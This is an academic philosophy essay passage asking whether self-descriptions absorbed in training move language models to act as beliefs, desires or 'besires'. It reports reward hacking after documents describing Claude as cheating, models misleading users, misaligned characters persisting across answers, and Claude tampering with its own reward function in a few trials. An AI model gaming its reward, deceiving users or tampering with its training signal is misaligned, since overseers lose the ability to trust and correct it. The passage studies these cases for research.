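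The fourth and most striking result would be that the model misleads users more often than before. The belief-only reading predicts this because the belief "I never deceive users" was helping to keep the model honest, and the model now believes that it misleads users in a fifth of its tasks. The standing-desire reading predicts the same result if the model's permanent aim is to behave as it expects to, because the figures have led it to expect less honesty from itself. The result would therefore show that the self-description affected conduct, but not that it did so without a desire.

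In the third result, the model reacts as a decent person would on learning that she had been rude, by admitting it and becoming more polite. A Humean can say that she already wanted to be polite. Post-training rewards honesty, so a model might also want to be honest. The researcher could repeat the experiment with a trait that nobody is likely to have rewarded. For example, the documents could say that the model always gives distances in kilometers, even though it often uses miles. If the figures made it switch to kilometers, a prior desire to be good would not explain the change, though a general desire to be consistent still could.

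Imran and colleagues did something like the first half of this experiment. GPT-4o's self-description changed to fit the evidence of its German replies, as a belief would, but they didn't test whether the new self-description then changed any other behavior. Vaugrante and colleagues measured both self-descriptions and behavior, and found that retraining on correct trivia improved the self-descriptions more than the behavior. But retraining changes a model's parameters directly, unlike showing it a record of what it has done.

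### Smith's arguments against besires

Even if an experiment produced the third result, Smith would deny that a single state was both a belief and a desire. He argues first that such a state is incoherent, because it would tend both to disappear and to persist in the presence of a perception that not-p.

Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that the two tendencies can concern different things. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. This defends moral beliefs, but it doesn't help with "I never deceive users", because a state with that content would have to bring about what it represents.

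Frost helpfully points out that Smith's account of desire combines two properties, persisting despite contrary evidence and disposing someone to act. Smith hasn't shown that they have to go together. A mental state could dispose its owner to make its content true while it lasted, and still give way to contrary evidence. If a model answered in German because it believed that it answers in German, its own replies would keep confirming the belief, so it would rarely see evidence against it.

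*A State of Besire* (2021) cites hope as an actual example. An employee whose boss says he won't get a raise will probably stop believing he'll get one, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next paycheck. His hope survives strong evidence, as a desire would, and disappears when the evidence is conclusive. But surviving strong evidence isn't enough to make something a desire. Fred's belief that it won't rain survives the storm clouds and would presumably end once he got wet, but it isn't a desire for dry weather.

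Smith's second argument is that even if besires are coherent, a person can believe that an action is right and have no desire to do it. Marcus, in *Wanting and Willing*, quotes him as saying that this is "always at least possible". Smith's main evidence is depression, which can apparently leave people's moral views intact while removing their motivation to act on them.

Bromwich objects that Smith assumes depression leaves the beliefs intact. Depressed people may say they ought to do something, but many studies have found that depression also impairs thinking. This weakens Smith's evidence, but he needs only one possible person who keeps the belief but loses the motivation, and a tendency toward gloomy thoughts doesn't show that such a person is impossible.

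Another reply is that some states with both directions of fit can't be split into a belief and a desire. *A State of Besire* gives the example of hope. Alex and Vera each have a lottery ticket. Both want to win and think it unlikely, but only Alex hopes to win. He daydreams about what he would buy, while Vera doesn't want to get her hopes up. A Humean could answer that their desires differ, since Vera also wants to avoid disappointment. Sinhababu thinks desire directs attention, so he could add that Alex's daydreams are a sign of a stronger desire.

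The belief-only reading doesn't depend on winning this argument, because it requires only that a belief can motivate a model without a separate desire, not that it always does. A belief with the power to motivate might fail to do so in some conditions, just as a fragile glass may survive a fall onto foam. Bromwich considers a weaker view of this sort for moral beliefs, but thinks it fails to capture the intuition that moral judgment necessarily motivates. We have no such intuition about "I answer in German", so this objection doesn't apply to it.

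Bromwich argues that all beliefs can motivate action without a separate desire. But she says that a belief disposes people to act as if it were true, not to make it true. A model that believed it never deceived users might tell them that they needn't check its work. It might not take more care to be honest, and might even take less. Her view therefore doesn't explain why believing a self-description would make it true.

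Even if belief and desire are separate states, a model could learn a belief from documents, and that belief could then produce a desire. Marcus distinguishes the question of whether one state can be both a belief and a desire from the question of whether reason can be a source of motivation in its own right.

### Knowing a description without enacting it

Models often recall a description without behaving as described, but few of these cases resemble Smith's example of the depressed person. For belief and motivation to be truly separate, a model would have to believe the description, apply it to itself and be able to act on it, but have no motivation to do so.

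Berglund and colleagues' small models could recall what the chatbots did but rarely did it themselves, at least partly because they lacked the ability. Google DeepMind's model had early versions that could name the intended values but didn't reliably show them. Those versions may have learned the values as facts about Gemini without applying them to their own replies.

The clerks that quoted the Charter and then chose the cheapest crew look more like people who know what they should do and don't do it. But the model may have forgotten some of the rules, or it may have had some motivation to follow the Charter and a stronger one to save money.

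The deflationary reading can easily explain all of these gaps. Asking a model about a behavior and giving it an opportunity to behave that way are different prompts, so training may strengthen its response to one more than the other. Someone who believes in besires could also say that a model that recalls a description without enacting it has only an ordinary belief. But if conduct is the only sign of a besire, no gap could be evidence against her view.

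Interpretability research might provide another sign. Suppose researchers could change a model's activations so that it stopped behaving honestly but still gave the same answers about its own honesty and drew the same inferences from them. If the model could still give honest reports when a user explicitly asked for them, lack of ability wouldn't explain the change in behavior, and the model would resemble Smith's depressed person more closely than any of the models above. If every change that removed the honest behavior also removed the self-description, that would be some evidence for a single state, although two separate states could also depend on the same activations.

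## Intentions understood as self-fulfilling beliefs

Someone who says "I'm going to the library" is both predicting what she will do and telling you what she has decided. According to cognitivism about intention, intending to do something is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. If this is right, people's beliefs about what they will do regularly lead them to do it, and a language model that acts on predictions about its own behavior would be less strange than it seems.

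Paul Grice noticed that "I intend to go, but I might not" sounds odd. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out that this is easy to explain if intending to do something includes believing that you will do it. Levy's *Why Cognitivism?* (2018) considers this argument and two others, based on how people plan around their intentions and how they know what they are doing, and finds none compelling. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* takes a middle position, arguing that anyone who intends to act must believe that she will, but that the belief is not part of the intention. On that view, the belief could accompany every intentional action without motivating it.

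### What separates an intention from a prediction

Cognitivists don't think that every belief about one's own future is an intention. *Velleman on Intention* (Holton, 2009) gives the example of an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he knows it does, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. A cognitivist has to explain what the insomniac's belief lacks that would make it an intention.

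In *Practical Reasoning* (1976), Gilbert Harman distinguished intentions from other self-fulfilling beliefs by how they are formed. An intention is a conclusion of practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do, whereas the insomniac formed his belief by noticing what usually happens to him. Marušić and Schwenkler defend a similar view in *Intending is Believing*. This view has difficulty with intentions that people form on the spur of the moment, for no particular reason.

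In *Practical Reflection* (1989), J. David Velleman defines an intention as an expectation that makes itself true, that the agent holds because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as having both these features. An insomniac's belief that he will stay awake can make itself true, but it isn't an intention, because he wants to sleep.

In 1986 Harman changed his mind and argued that an intention is a belief about one's own action that can guide and motivate the action through practical thought. Kieran Setiya developed this view in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). The insomniac's belief isn't an intention on this view because it keeps him awake without guiding anything he does.

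For language models, Setiya's version is closest to the belief-only reading, because the belief itself can motivate. A Humean might reply that such a belief is also a desire. In his encyclopedia entry, Setiya reports wide agreement that intending to do something entails wanting to do it, at least in the thin sense in which trying to get something is a sign of wanting it. Velleman's version is closer to the standing-desire reading, because the belief can motivate the agent only in combination with an existing desire.

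### The desire to understand oneself

That desire is for self-knowledge. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman explains that an agent wants to know what he is doing, and that he knows this mainly by first knowing what he is about to do. Suppose he expects to go to the library. His own behavior would puzzle him if he went somewhere else, so his desire to understand himself gives him a reason to go to the library, and his expectation comes true.

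This fits Smith's formula for a motivating reason. The agent desires to know what he is doing (ψ) and believes he will know if he goes where he expected to go (φ). Velleman later replaced the desire with an aim that operates below the level of the person, but something still has to make the agent favor actions that match his expectations.

Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, illustrates the mechanism with a robot borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The robot, Gilbert, tells the story of its own life as it rolls around a university department. Dennett imagined the story following the robot's movements, so that if someone locks Gilbert in a closet, the story includes that event. Velleman adds that the movements could also follow the story. Suppose one of Gilbert's programs is sending it to the supply closet for batteries while another is sending it to the library for a professor's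 book. If Gilbert says "I'm heading for the library", it goes there instead of the closet because it is disposed to keep its life and its story in agreement.

The announcement alone doesn't determine where Gilbert goes. If Gilbert badly needed batteries, saying "library" probably wouldn't stop it from going to the closet, and if no program favored the library, it wouldn't go there. Velleman accepts a similar limit for people. Thinking of yourself as interested in jazz may help you become interested in it, but thinking that you are Napoleon won't make you Napoleon.

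Velleman cites research on self-concept in support, including Greenwald's study of voters and experiments in which people retaliated more or less depending on how angry they believed they were. A wish for approval could explain some of these results just as well as a desire for self-knowledge. *Verdictive Organization of Desire* argues that self-conceptions would be partly self-fulfilling even on an ordinary belief-desire account, without Velleman's special assumptions.

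Rae Langton objects that Velleman's theory implies people are wrong about why they act. In *Intention as Faith* (2004), she describes a shopper who puts butter in her basket. If asked whether she did it in order to know what she was doing, the shopper would say no. Velleman compares the aim of knowing what we are doing to the aim of avoiding pain as we move around, which guides us without our thinking about it. Langton answers that people would accept the explanation about pain once someone suggested it, but would still reject the one about butter. This is a real problem for his theory but doesn't refute it, because people are often wrong about their own motives.

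### Predictions that nobody intends

Michael Bratman thinks of intentions as plans, which we use to coordinate with other people and with our own later selves. He objects that Velleman's mechanism applies to too many expectations. If people generally tend to do what they expect to do, then someone who expects to trip over a step or mispronounce a word should feel some motivation to do so.

Velleman can say that these expectations aren't intentions, since the person doesn't want them to come true. But Bratman's objection is about the tendency to do what one expects to do, which should operate on any expectation. The robot example suggests a better reply, which is that the tendency only makes a difference between actions the agent already has some motive to take, and nobody has a motive to trip. This answers the objection only by letting the agent's other desires explain much of what the agent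 does.

The idea Bratman considers absurd may be true of language models. Hu's documents about reward hacking described Claude as cheating, and two of the models then cheated more. If a model tends to do whatever it expects to do, developers should worry about accurate but unflattering descriptions as well as false ones. A researcher could test for this tendency by inserting "I'll probably make an arithmetic slip in the third step" at the start of a model's solution and counting the slips in that step, with the same warning about a different system as a control. More slips after the first-person version would suggest that the model fulfills predictions that nobody would choose to fulfill, although a model imitating a careless student would produce the same result.

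Bratman also argues that people can intend to do something without believing that they will. You might intend to stop at a bookstore on the way home while knowing that you're forgetful and may ride past it. Some cognitivists reply that you intend only to try. Others say that belief comes in degrees, and that forming the intention makes you more confident that you'll stop.

### Writing with one's eyes shut

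Elizabeth Anscombe described writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If the chalk is faulty and no words appear, her belief that she is writing the sentence is false. She called this kind of mistake one "of performance". It differs from misjudging the evidence, as someone would who misread a sentence already on the board.

Like the shopper's mistake, this one is in the action, whereas the detective's is in the record. That is a problem for any theory on which an intention is simply a belief. Setiya's version can answer part of the objection, because a belief that functions to guide an action could set a standard for the action as well as describe it. But he then has to explain why this belief sets a standard when an ordinary prediction doesn't. The fact that it guides the action may not be enough, since a faulty prediction can guide people too.

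Researchers can easily look for the same difference in a model's output. Suppose a model writes "Here are the countries in alphabetical order", and then puts Peru before Chile. If a researcher asks it to make the answer consistent, it could reorder the list or change the heading. Reordering would look like correcting a performance. To check that the model isn't just fixing whatever comes last, she could place the heading after the list in half of the trials. She would also need cases where the user hadn't asked for alphabetical order, because such a request would explain which part the model changed.

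### Believing ahead of the evidence

Langton's main example comes from the philosopher William James. A climber in the Alps can escape only by making a terrible leap, and he has no evidence that he can do it. He will jump well and survive if he is confident, but will hesitate, lose his strength and fall if he doubts himself, so either belief makes itself true.

In Holton's less dramatic version, a box contains a card that has whatever color you believe it has. Could you form a belief about its color? Langton doubts that people can form beliefs in this way and questions whether they should. Beliefs are supposed to follow the facts, but here there is no fact until the belief exists. Grice similarly worried that cognitivism turns decision into "licensed wishful thinking".

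Harman and Velleman reply that someone may form a belief without prior evidence if she knows that it will be true once she has formed it, because she will then have enough evidence for it. Critics object that the climber could meet this condition too, and his belief that he will make the leap still looks like faith. Setiya answers that knowing how to do something exempts a person from the usual demand for evidence. Someone who knows how to walk to the library can settle that she will go there just by deciding to, but the climber doesn't know how to make the leap.

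A small model shows why evidence gives out in such cases. Let p be the probability an agent gives to doing something, and let f(p) be the probability that it does it, given that expectation. Suppose

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

One way to get this curve is to have the agent imagine the occasion three times, picturing itself acting with probability p each time, and then do what it pictured at least twice. An expectation is accurate when f(p) = p, which rearranges to

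p(1 − p)(1 − 2p) = 0

So expectations of 0, 0.5 and 1 are all accurate, but only 0 and 1 are stable. If the agent keeps revising its expectation to match how often it acts, an expectation of 0.6 rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97, and an expectation of 0.4 falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. The slope of the curve, 6p − 6p², is 1.5 at 0.5, so small errors there grow by half with each revision. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so small errors disappear.

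An agent that has settled at 1 has a long record of acting, and one that has settled at 0 has an equally long record of not acting. Each record is excellent evidence for the agent's expectation, but it exists only because of where the agent started. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman bases a theory of freedom on this feature: someone can be in a position to affirm any of several incompatible statements about what she will do, and be right whichever she affirms.

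A desire for self-knowledge rules out the middle point, where the agent never knows what it will do next, but it is satisfied equally well at 0 and at 1. The choice between those two has to depend on something else. James's climber wants to live, and Velleman's robot picks the continuation that makes the most sense given its circumstances and its other motives. The shape of the curve may also depend on desire. People who expect to trip are more careful because they don't want to trip, so the curve for tripping might be f(p) = 0.3(1 − p), which slopes downward and has only one accurate expectation, at about 0.23. A Humean can argue that we need to know what the agent wants to say which kind of curve applies.

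### Training, where other people write the description

None of these philosophers discusses language models, so what follows extends their theories. In training, the description comes from the developer or the internet, and the model learns it because it appears in the text. A description that moves the model from 0.4 to 0.6 on the curve before the first revision would change where the model ends up, while one that moves it from 0.1 to 0.3 would have no lasting effect.

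However, ordinary training on documents doesn't include the revisions. The documents stay the same whatever the model does, so its expectation of its own behavior depends on the text rather than on what it has done. A feedback loop forms only if the model's behavior gets back into training data, as when people publish accounts of what a model did and its successors learn from them. Turner's worry about self-fulfilling misalignment is partly about this kind of loop across several generations of models.

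Hu's results allow a rough estimate of how strong such a loop would be. Suppose, generously, that the most capable model fully believed the documents, so that its rates of 9.1% after the "always" set and 3.5% after the "never" set are f(1) and f(0). Suppose too that the curve between them is a straight line:

f(p) = 0.035 + 0.056p

The only accurate expectation is then 0.035 / 0.944, or about 3.7%, and it is stable. A model that was certain it always cheats would cheat 9.1% of the time, and if it then revised its expectation to 9.1%, it would cheat about 4% of the time. On these assumptions, the description influences the behavior but is far from self-fulfilling.

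Tice's base models covered a much wider range, from 1% to 74% misaligned, though on questions that their documents nearly answered. Two points also aren't enough to show whether the curve bends between them. A researcher could find out by training copies of a model on documents that state different rates of a behavior, such as "Claude cuts corners in 20% of its tasks", and measuring how often each copy cuts corners. A curve that crossed the line f(p) = p three times would be evidence of two stable characters, with a threshold between them.

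A description might also change what the model wants. Langton gives a human example, in which someone who believes she is Australian hears from a credible authority that all Australians love watching cricket. She concludes that she will love it, and as a result she comes to love it. She then watches cricket for its own sake and no longer needs the belief to motivate her. On the new-desire reading, documents that attribute values to Claude could produce a desire in the same way. To test whether the model's conduct depends on a new desire or still on the belief, a researcher could convince the model that the documents were wrong about it and see whether the conduct continued.

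### Generation, where each word becomes evidence

A language model predicts each token from the preceding text, including what it has already written. According to Marks and colleagues, the model's own words therefore become evidence about which character is speaking.

In the earlier illustration, two equally likely AI characters choose the misaligned option 85% and 5% of the time, so the model's first answer has a 45% chance of being misaligned. If it is misaligned, the weight on the worse character rises from 50% to 94%, and the chance that the next answer is misaligned rises to 81%. If the first answer is aligned, the weight on the worse character falls to 14%, and the chance that the next answer is misaligned falls to 16%. The model's next answer therefore tends to match its first, even though no one instructed it to be consistent and both characters were equally likely at the start.

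Unlike the curve, this process has no preferred direction. The average of the two new weights, allowing for how often each occurs, is

0.45 × 0.944 + 0.55 × 0.136 = 0.50

Each conversation tends to settle on one character, but the mix of characters across many conversations stays the same unless the software favors likely outputs. A setting called temperature can make it do so. At a temperature of 0.5, the odds between two options are squared, which raises a probability of 0.6 to 0.69. If the answers in the illustration were single tokens, the first would be misaligned 40% of the time instead of 45%, and the average weight on the worse character would drop to 46%. Over many answers, this would push conversations toward the character that was more likely at the start.

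Settling on a character by chance isn't much like forming an intention. A closer case is a model that writes "I'll run the tests before changing anything" and then runs them. Like Gilbert's announcement, that sentence is a prediction that helps bring about what it predicts. It can also follow a comparison of several options, as Harman's earlier view requires, and lead to further planning, as his later view requires.

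Such sentences don't always guide what follows, since some of the clerks quoted the Charter and still chose the cheapest crew. Even when a model states a plan and then carries it out, the task might have produced both the plan and the action. Editing the sentence can test whether it affected the action. If changing "before" to "after" in the model's own text reverses the order in which the model works, the sentence had an effect, though the model might be obeying it as it would an instruction. Attributing the same sentence to another AI working on the task would help show whether the model treats it as an instruction or as its own intention.

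### Which conditions models meet

The table applies the conditions that these philosophers propose to descriptions learned in training and to plans that a model writes while it works.

| Condition | Descriptions learned in training | Plans written during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the agent's own conduct | Met only if the model applies the description to itself | Met in form, since the plan says "I" in the assistant's turn |
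| Helps to make itself true | Met in some experiments, weakly or not at all in others | Likely, but a common cause is hard to exclude |
| The agent holds it because she wants it to come true | Fails, because other people chose the text | Untested |
| Represents itself as self-fulfilling | Untested | Untested |
| Results from practical reasoning | Fails | Met in form when the model first compares options in writing |
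| Guides the choice of further steps | Untested | Met in form when later steps follow the plan |
| A mismatch counts against the conduct | Untested | Untested |

A description learned from documents is therefore probably not an intention, even when it changes what the model does. It resembles the insomniac's belief, which keeps him awake whether he likes it or not. The comparison is imperfect because the insomniac wants to sleep, and a model may have no comparable wish that the description frustrates.

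Training could come closer to meeting the conditions that fail. A developer could ask a model to weigh two descriptions and choose one, then train it on documents based on its choice. A second copy would train on the same documents, but a coin toss would pick the description. If the first copy lived up to the description more reliably, even after the record of its choice was removed from the prompt, its earlier reasoning might have made a difference. But the first copy may already have preferred that description, so the fairest comparison would use only cases where both copies had ranked it first.

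## Could next-token prediction be the desire behind it?

A description that a model absorbs in training probably isn't an intention, but a Humean can still explain why the model acts as described. She needs a desire that the model had before it read the documents. This may be a desire to predict text well, since a base model is trained only to predict text.

### The case for a permanent aim

On the standing-desire reading, the desire in Smith's formula for a motivating reason would be to continue the text accurately (ψ), and the action it motivates would be writing Pangolin's reply in German (φ).

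The strongest point in favor of this explanation is that it covers many cases. A model also has beliefs about Napoleon, and they affect what it writes when it is writing Napoleon's lines. If beliefs about characters could produce behavior by themselves, we would need to explain why each one does so only when the model is writing that character. A single aim, to continue the text accurately, explains this for Pangolin, Napoleon and Claude. It also explains why a model might enact an unflattering description. Velleman gives the desire for self-understanding a similar role in people.

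*Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) describes how a model could acquire the beliefs it needs. When predicting a text, the model infers things about whoever produced it, such as what that person was trying to communicate, and these inferences shape its predictions. The paper suggests that many poor outputs come from mistakes in these inferences rather than in grammar.

### Essays for pandas

Some evidence about what makes models write better also fits the idea that they aim to predict the next token. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models try harder for outcomes they say they prefer. Seven models first made repeated choices between pairs of outcomes, and chose consistently. For example, they preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches.

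The team then told each model that it was entering an essay competition and that a sponsor would fund an outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if its essay won. The judges would see only the essay, which was on an unrelated topic, such as bike lanes. A panel of three models compared essays written for outcomes the writer had ranked high with those written for outcomes it had ranked low. The team repeated the test with grant abstracts, incident reports and translations.

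No model reliably did better work on any task when it preferred the outcome at stake. Sinhababu's account of desire implies that stronger desires motivate more strongly, but larger differences in preference did not lead to more wins. Even when the stakes were 1,000 human lives, models wrote no better than in a competition with nothing at stake.

Telling the models to try harder did improve their work on all four tasks, and calling them "world-class" instead of "skilled" improved the essays and grant abstracts. The team also tracked 59 features of the text, such as length and the use of rare words. After the instruction to try harder, 88% of these features moved in the direction the judges favored. For the preferred outcomes, the figure was 53%, which is about chance.

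A model that aims only to write what the prompt calls for should behave roughly like this. "World-class essayist" indicates the kind of essay to expect, while the pandas have nothing to do with bike lanes. But a person who cared about pandas would presumably put more effort into the essay, and a good predictor should account for that. Models also did worse work overall when winning would fund something harmful, such as research on bioweapons. This could reflect an aversion learned in post-training, and Sinhababu counts aversions as desires.

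*Do LLMs Have Desires?* argues that we should assume models have no desires until there is evidence that they do, though its results don't prove this. Nahum and colleagues found that models' reported motivation did predict which tasks they chose. The paper replies that when a model reports how much it likes a task, it may only be predicting how well it will do.

### A simulator without aims

Since 2022, some alignment researchers have thought of base models as simulators. In this view, the trained network is like the laws of physics, and the characters in its text are like objects that follow those laws. The network has no goals, though its characters can. The same network can generate a hero and the rival who defeats her, and both disappear when the scene changes. Soon after GPT-3 appeared, Chalmers similarly compared it to a chameleon that can take the shape of many agents.

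Supporters of the simulator view object that a system that really wanted to predict text would also want text to be easier to predict. The usual measure of prediction error shows why. If q is the true probability distribution over the next token and p is the model's, the average error is

−Σ q(x) log₂ p(x) = H(q) + D(q‖p)

H(q) is the uncertainty in the text itself, which no predictor can avoid, and D(q‖p) is the extra error from the model's mistakes. For a fair coin, H is 1 bit. A model that gives heads a 90% chance has an average error of 1.74 bits, 0.74 bits of which come from its mistake.

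Pretraining can reduce only the second term, because the text already exists. An agent that wanted a low error could also reduce the first term, for example by swapping the coin for one that always lands heads. Pretraining gives a model no practice at this, because the model doesn't write the text it predicts.

The lack of practice means that accurate prediction during training is poor evidence for a desire to predict accurately. The desire could still exist, since people sometimes pursue their goals by means they have never tried.

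### Selection for accuracy and wanting accuracy

Turner made the same point about reinforcement learning in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay he published in 2022 as TurnTrout. He argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot was probably processing information about trash when it acted, so the reward strengthens its tendency to recognize trash and pick it up. The reward strengthens a tendency to seek reward only if thoughts about reward helped produce the action.

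Evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that primarily pursue it. Turner uses this to answer the objection that training should produce agents that want reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. Selection also favors pursuing anything that reliably accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

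He thinks a training loss such as prediction error can similarly change a model without becoming its goal. One model might want accurate continuations and work out how to produce them, while another might simply produce them. If their outputs were the same, their losses would be too, so training would have no basis for favoring either.

*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the states an agent acts to bring about from the metric that measures whether its learning succeeds. The two are easy to confuse in people because we act and learn at the same time. A language model with fixed parameters has stopped learning, so prediction error no longer affects it. If it still aims to predict accurately, that aim must be part of how the trained model works.

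*When is reward ever the optimization target* relays an objection to Turner's argument from the writer Gwern, who maintains that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize for reward. But that dispute is about what particular algorithms produce. Even if Gwern is right, the word "objective" alone doesn't show that a model wants what its training measured.

A base model might also have picked up the aim of predicting the next token from descriptions. Its training text includes many statements that language models try to predict the next word, and it could act these out just as it acts out statements about German. If so, this aim couldn't be the original desire that explains how descriptions affect behavior.

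### After reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a model for more than prediction before they release it. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates this with a dirty joke. ChatGPT might be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word, but it will often give a different punchline because its training discouraged swearing.

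This example gives the Humean some support, because if a model can expect one word and write another, something besides the expectation must affect what it writes. But it can't be a desire to continue the joke in the most likely way.

If prediction were the only desire behind enacted descriptions, they should lose their influence once another aim replaces it. Some of them don't, and the mathematics of a common training method suggests why. The method rewards a model's replies but penalizes it for moving too far from the original model, π₀. In the ideal case, the new model gives a reply y the probability

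π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new odds between two replies are therefore the old odds multiplied by exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards.

Suppose that training on documents raises the chance of a dishonest reply from 1% to 10%. If honest and dishonest replies then earn the same reward, the chance stays at 10%. If honest replies earn 4β more, it falls to about 0.2%, compared with 0.02% without the documents, so the documents still make dishonesty about ten times as likely. Later training that rewarded dishonesty would have more dishonest replies to reinforce in the model trained on the documents.

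Hu and colleagues found something similar when models that showed little trace of the "always" documents began reasoning about reward again in a new environment. The formula is only a rough guide to such results, because developers often use a very small penalty and stop training well before the model reaches the ideal solution. Still, it shows how descriptions could keep influencing a model under a new objective even if no desire to predict remains.

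Experiments give mixed results on whether the documents' effect lasts through reinforcement learning. The effect of Kutasov's constitution documents did last, although the training also rewarded harmlessness. The Charter documents had little effect on the clerks after reinforcement learning on ambiguous assignments. Someone defending the standing-desire reading can say the aim survived in the first case and weakened in the second, but they would need a way to measure the aim separately from the behavior it is supposed to explain.

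### When a desire explains behavior

Several philosophers attribute desires to language models. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations of what it does, then use assumptions about how mental states relate to one another to infer what else must be true of its mind. They criticize skeptics who dismiss a system as "just" something simpler.

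In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that language models transmit human content, much as a printing press does, but they find a difficulty when a model invents a name for something new. No earlier author used that name, so it can't have inherited its reference from one. The name's reference would be easier to explain if the model had beliefs, desires and intentions of its own.

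A model could have beliefs and desires under interpretationism, the theory that a system has them if attributing them to it explains its behavior well. Chalmers, quoted by Congdon, says that language models plausibly have both if the theory is correct. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models have genuine internal representations, but find the evidence about their dispositions to act inconclusive. An agent with desires should pursue its goals fairly consistently, but a model's behavior can change a lot with the prompt.

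A desire to continue the text accurately could stay the same through every change of character, so it would avoid the problem of instability. But it would explain little, because it fits a German reply as well as an English one, and a confession as well as a lie. The differences between these replies come entirely from what the model expects the text to contain. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, observes that people answer questions for reasons, which involve wanting something and believing something about their listeners. A desire that is the same in every conversation doesn't give a model that kind of reason for any particular answer.

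Nagel identified the general problem in *The Possibility of Altruism*. Suppose a woman saves money because it will benefit her in old age. We can truthfully say she wants to be comfortable then. But we may attribute that desire to her only because the thought of old age moved her to save. If so, the desire is real but doesn't explain how the thought moved her.

A Humean can answer that a permanent desire may still explain something. Someone who wants milk may go to the corner shop or the supermarket depending on her beliefs, but her desire is the same either way. However, we can tell that she has the desire because other people with the same beliefs don't want milk and stay at home. The parallel case would be a base model that expects German but has no desire to continue the text accurately. It is hard to see what that would be, because a base model's output is a set of probabilities for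 the next token, and those probabilities are its expectation. The surrounding software then picks a token, so the model has no further step at which a desire could make a difference.

Lewis Carroll's story *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why the step from expectation to output may not need a desire. The Tortoise accepts two premises about a triangle but not the conclusion that follows from them. Achilles asks him to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts it but still doesn't accept the conclusion. They now need a fourth premise to link the first three to the conclusion, and so on without end. A rule of inference can't be just another premise, because a thinker has to be able to move from premises to a conclusion.

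The same holds for action. If a model needed a desire to turn its expectation into output, we could ask what turns the desire and expectation together into output, and adding a desire to satisfy its desires would only raise the question again. At some point, the system must simply produce output from the states it has. So we can't assume that an expectation needs a desire to lead to output, though a Humean can still say that the regress stops at desire and belief together. In a base model, prediction looks more like Carroll's rule of inference than like a premise.

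The answer is less clear for a post-trained model, as the joke shows. One could search its activations for a state that works as a desire. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* sets out a method that classifies an internal state as a belief, desire or intention if it fits exactly one of three functional profiles, but it questions how well current interpretability tools can support such conclusions. A besire would also be a problem, because it would presumably fit two of the profiles and so count as neither a belief nor a desire.

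### Documents that create a desire

On the new-desire reading, a Humean doesn't have to find an earlier aim behind the desire. Sinhababu's second thesis limits only reasoning, and adjusting parameters to make a document more likely is not reasoning in the ordinary sense, because the model doesn't infer from a premise about Claude that it should want honesty.

One objection is that training sometimes resembles inference. Huang's models, for example, drew conclusions about people they had only partly learned about. If a model similarly inferred "I want honesty" from facts about Claude, that belief might have led to the desire through something like reasoning. But the inference would produce only a belief about what the model wants, and a further causal step would have to produce the desire. The case would conflict with Sinhababu's thesis only if that step also counted as reasoning.

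In a later defense of his 2022 essay, Turner describes one way documents could lead to a new desire. He now thinks it more likely than he did then that models will pursue reward for its own sake, partly because they may learn a stereotype that smart AIs always try to get reward, and later see themselves as smart AIs. He had also assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in reinforcement learning. But language models have already been trained on text about reward, so the thought of reward can already be there for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

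In this account, the model gets a thought from the description, and reinforcement turns that thought into a lasting motive. Turner still expects that standard training won't produce a model with such a motive without special encouragement. As evidence, he cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Claude tampered with its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

He also suggests that if a reward-seeker ever appeared, researchers could test whether descriptions of AI were responsible by repeating the training on a model that had never read about AI. If only the original model pursued reward, reinforcement alone would not explain the desire.

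We can't determine what a model wants just from the reasons it writes. According to Turner, a model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" could be speaking loosely about doing well, imitating how AIs talk, seeking reward as a step toward some other goal, or valuing reward itself. Any of these could explain why Hu's models wrote more about reward after the "always" documents.

A better test would adapt the essay competition. A team could train a model on documents saying that it cares deeply about pandas, then check whether its essays about bike lanes improve when pandas are at stake. A control model would read the same documents about a different AI. If only the first model's essays improved, that would show that the documents had made the stakes affect how well it wrote, which the models' existing preferences failed to do. This result would not rule out the standing-desire reading,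 because the model might be predicting how a panda lover would write.

### What each reading predicts

The four readings often predict the same behavior, but their predictions differ when circumstances change. The table assumes that the standing desire is for accurate prediction and that the described behavior earns no reward of its own.

| Reading | Training replaces prediction with another objective | The model learns that the description was false | The model can make its surroundings more predictable |
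|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-only | Conduct lasts as long as the belief does | Conduct stops | No tendency to do so |
| Standing-desire | Conduct fades if the aim does, even if the belief remains | Conduct stops | Does so when it costs little |
| New-desire | Conduct lasts as long as the new desire does | Conduct continues, at least for a while | No tendency to do so |
| Deflationary | Conduct lasts where training leaves the associations intact | Depends on how closely the correction resembles the test | No tendency beyond repeating familiar patterns |

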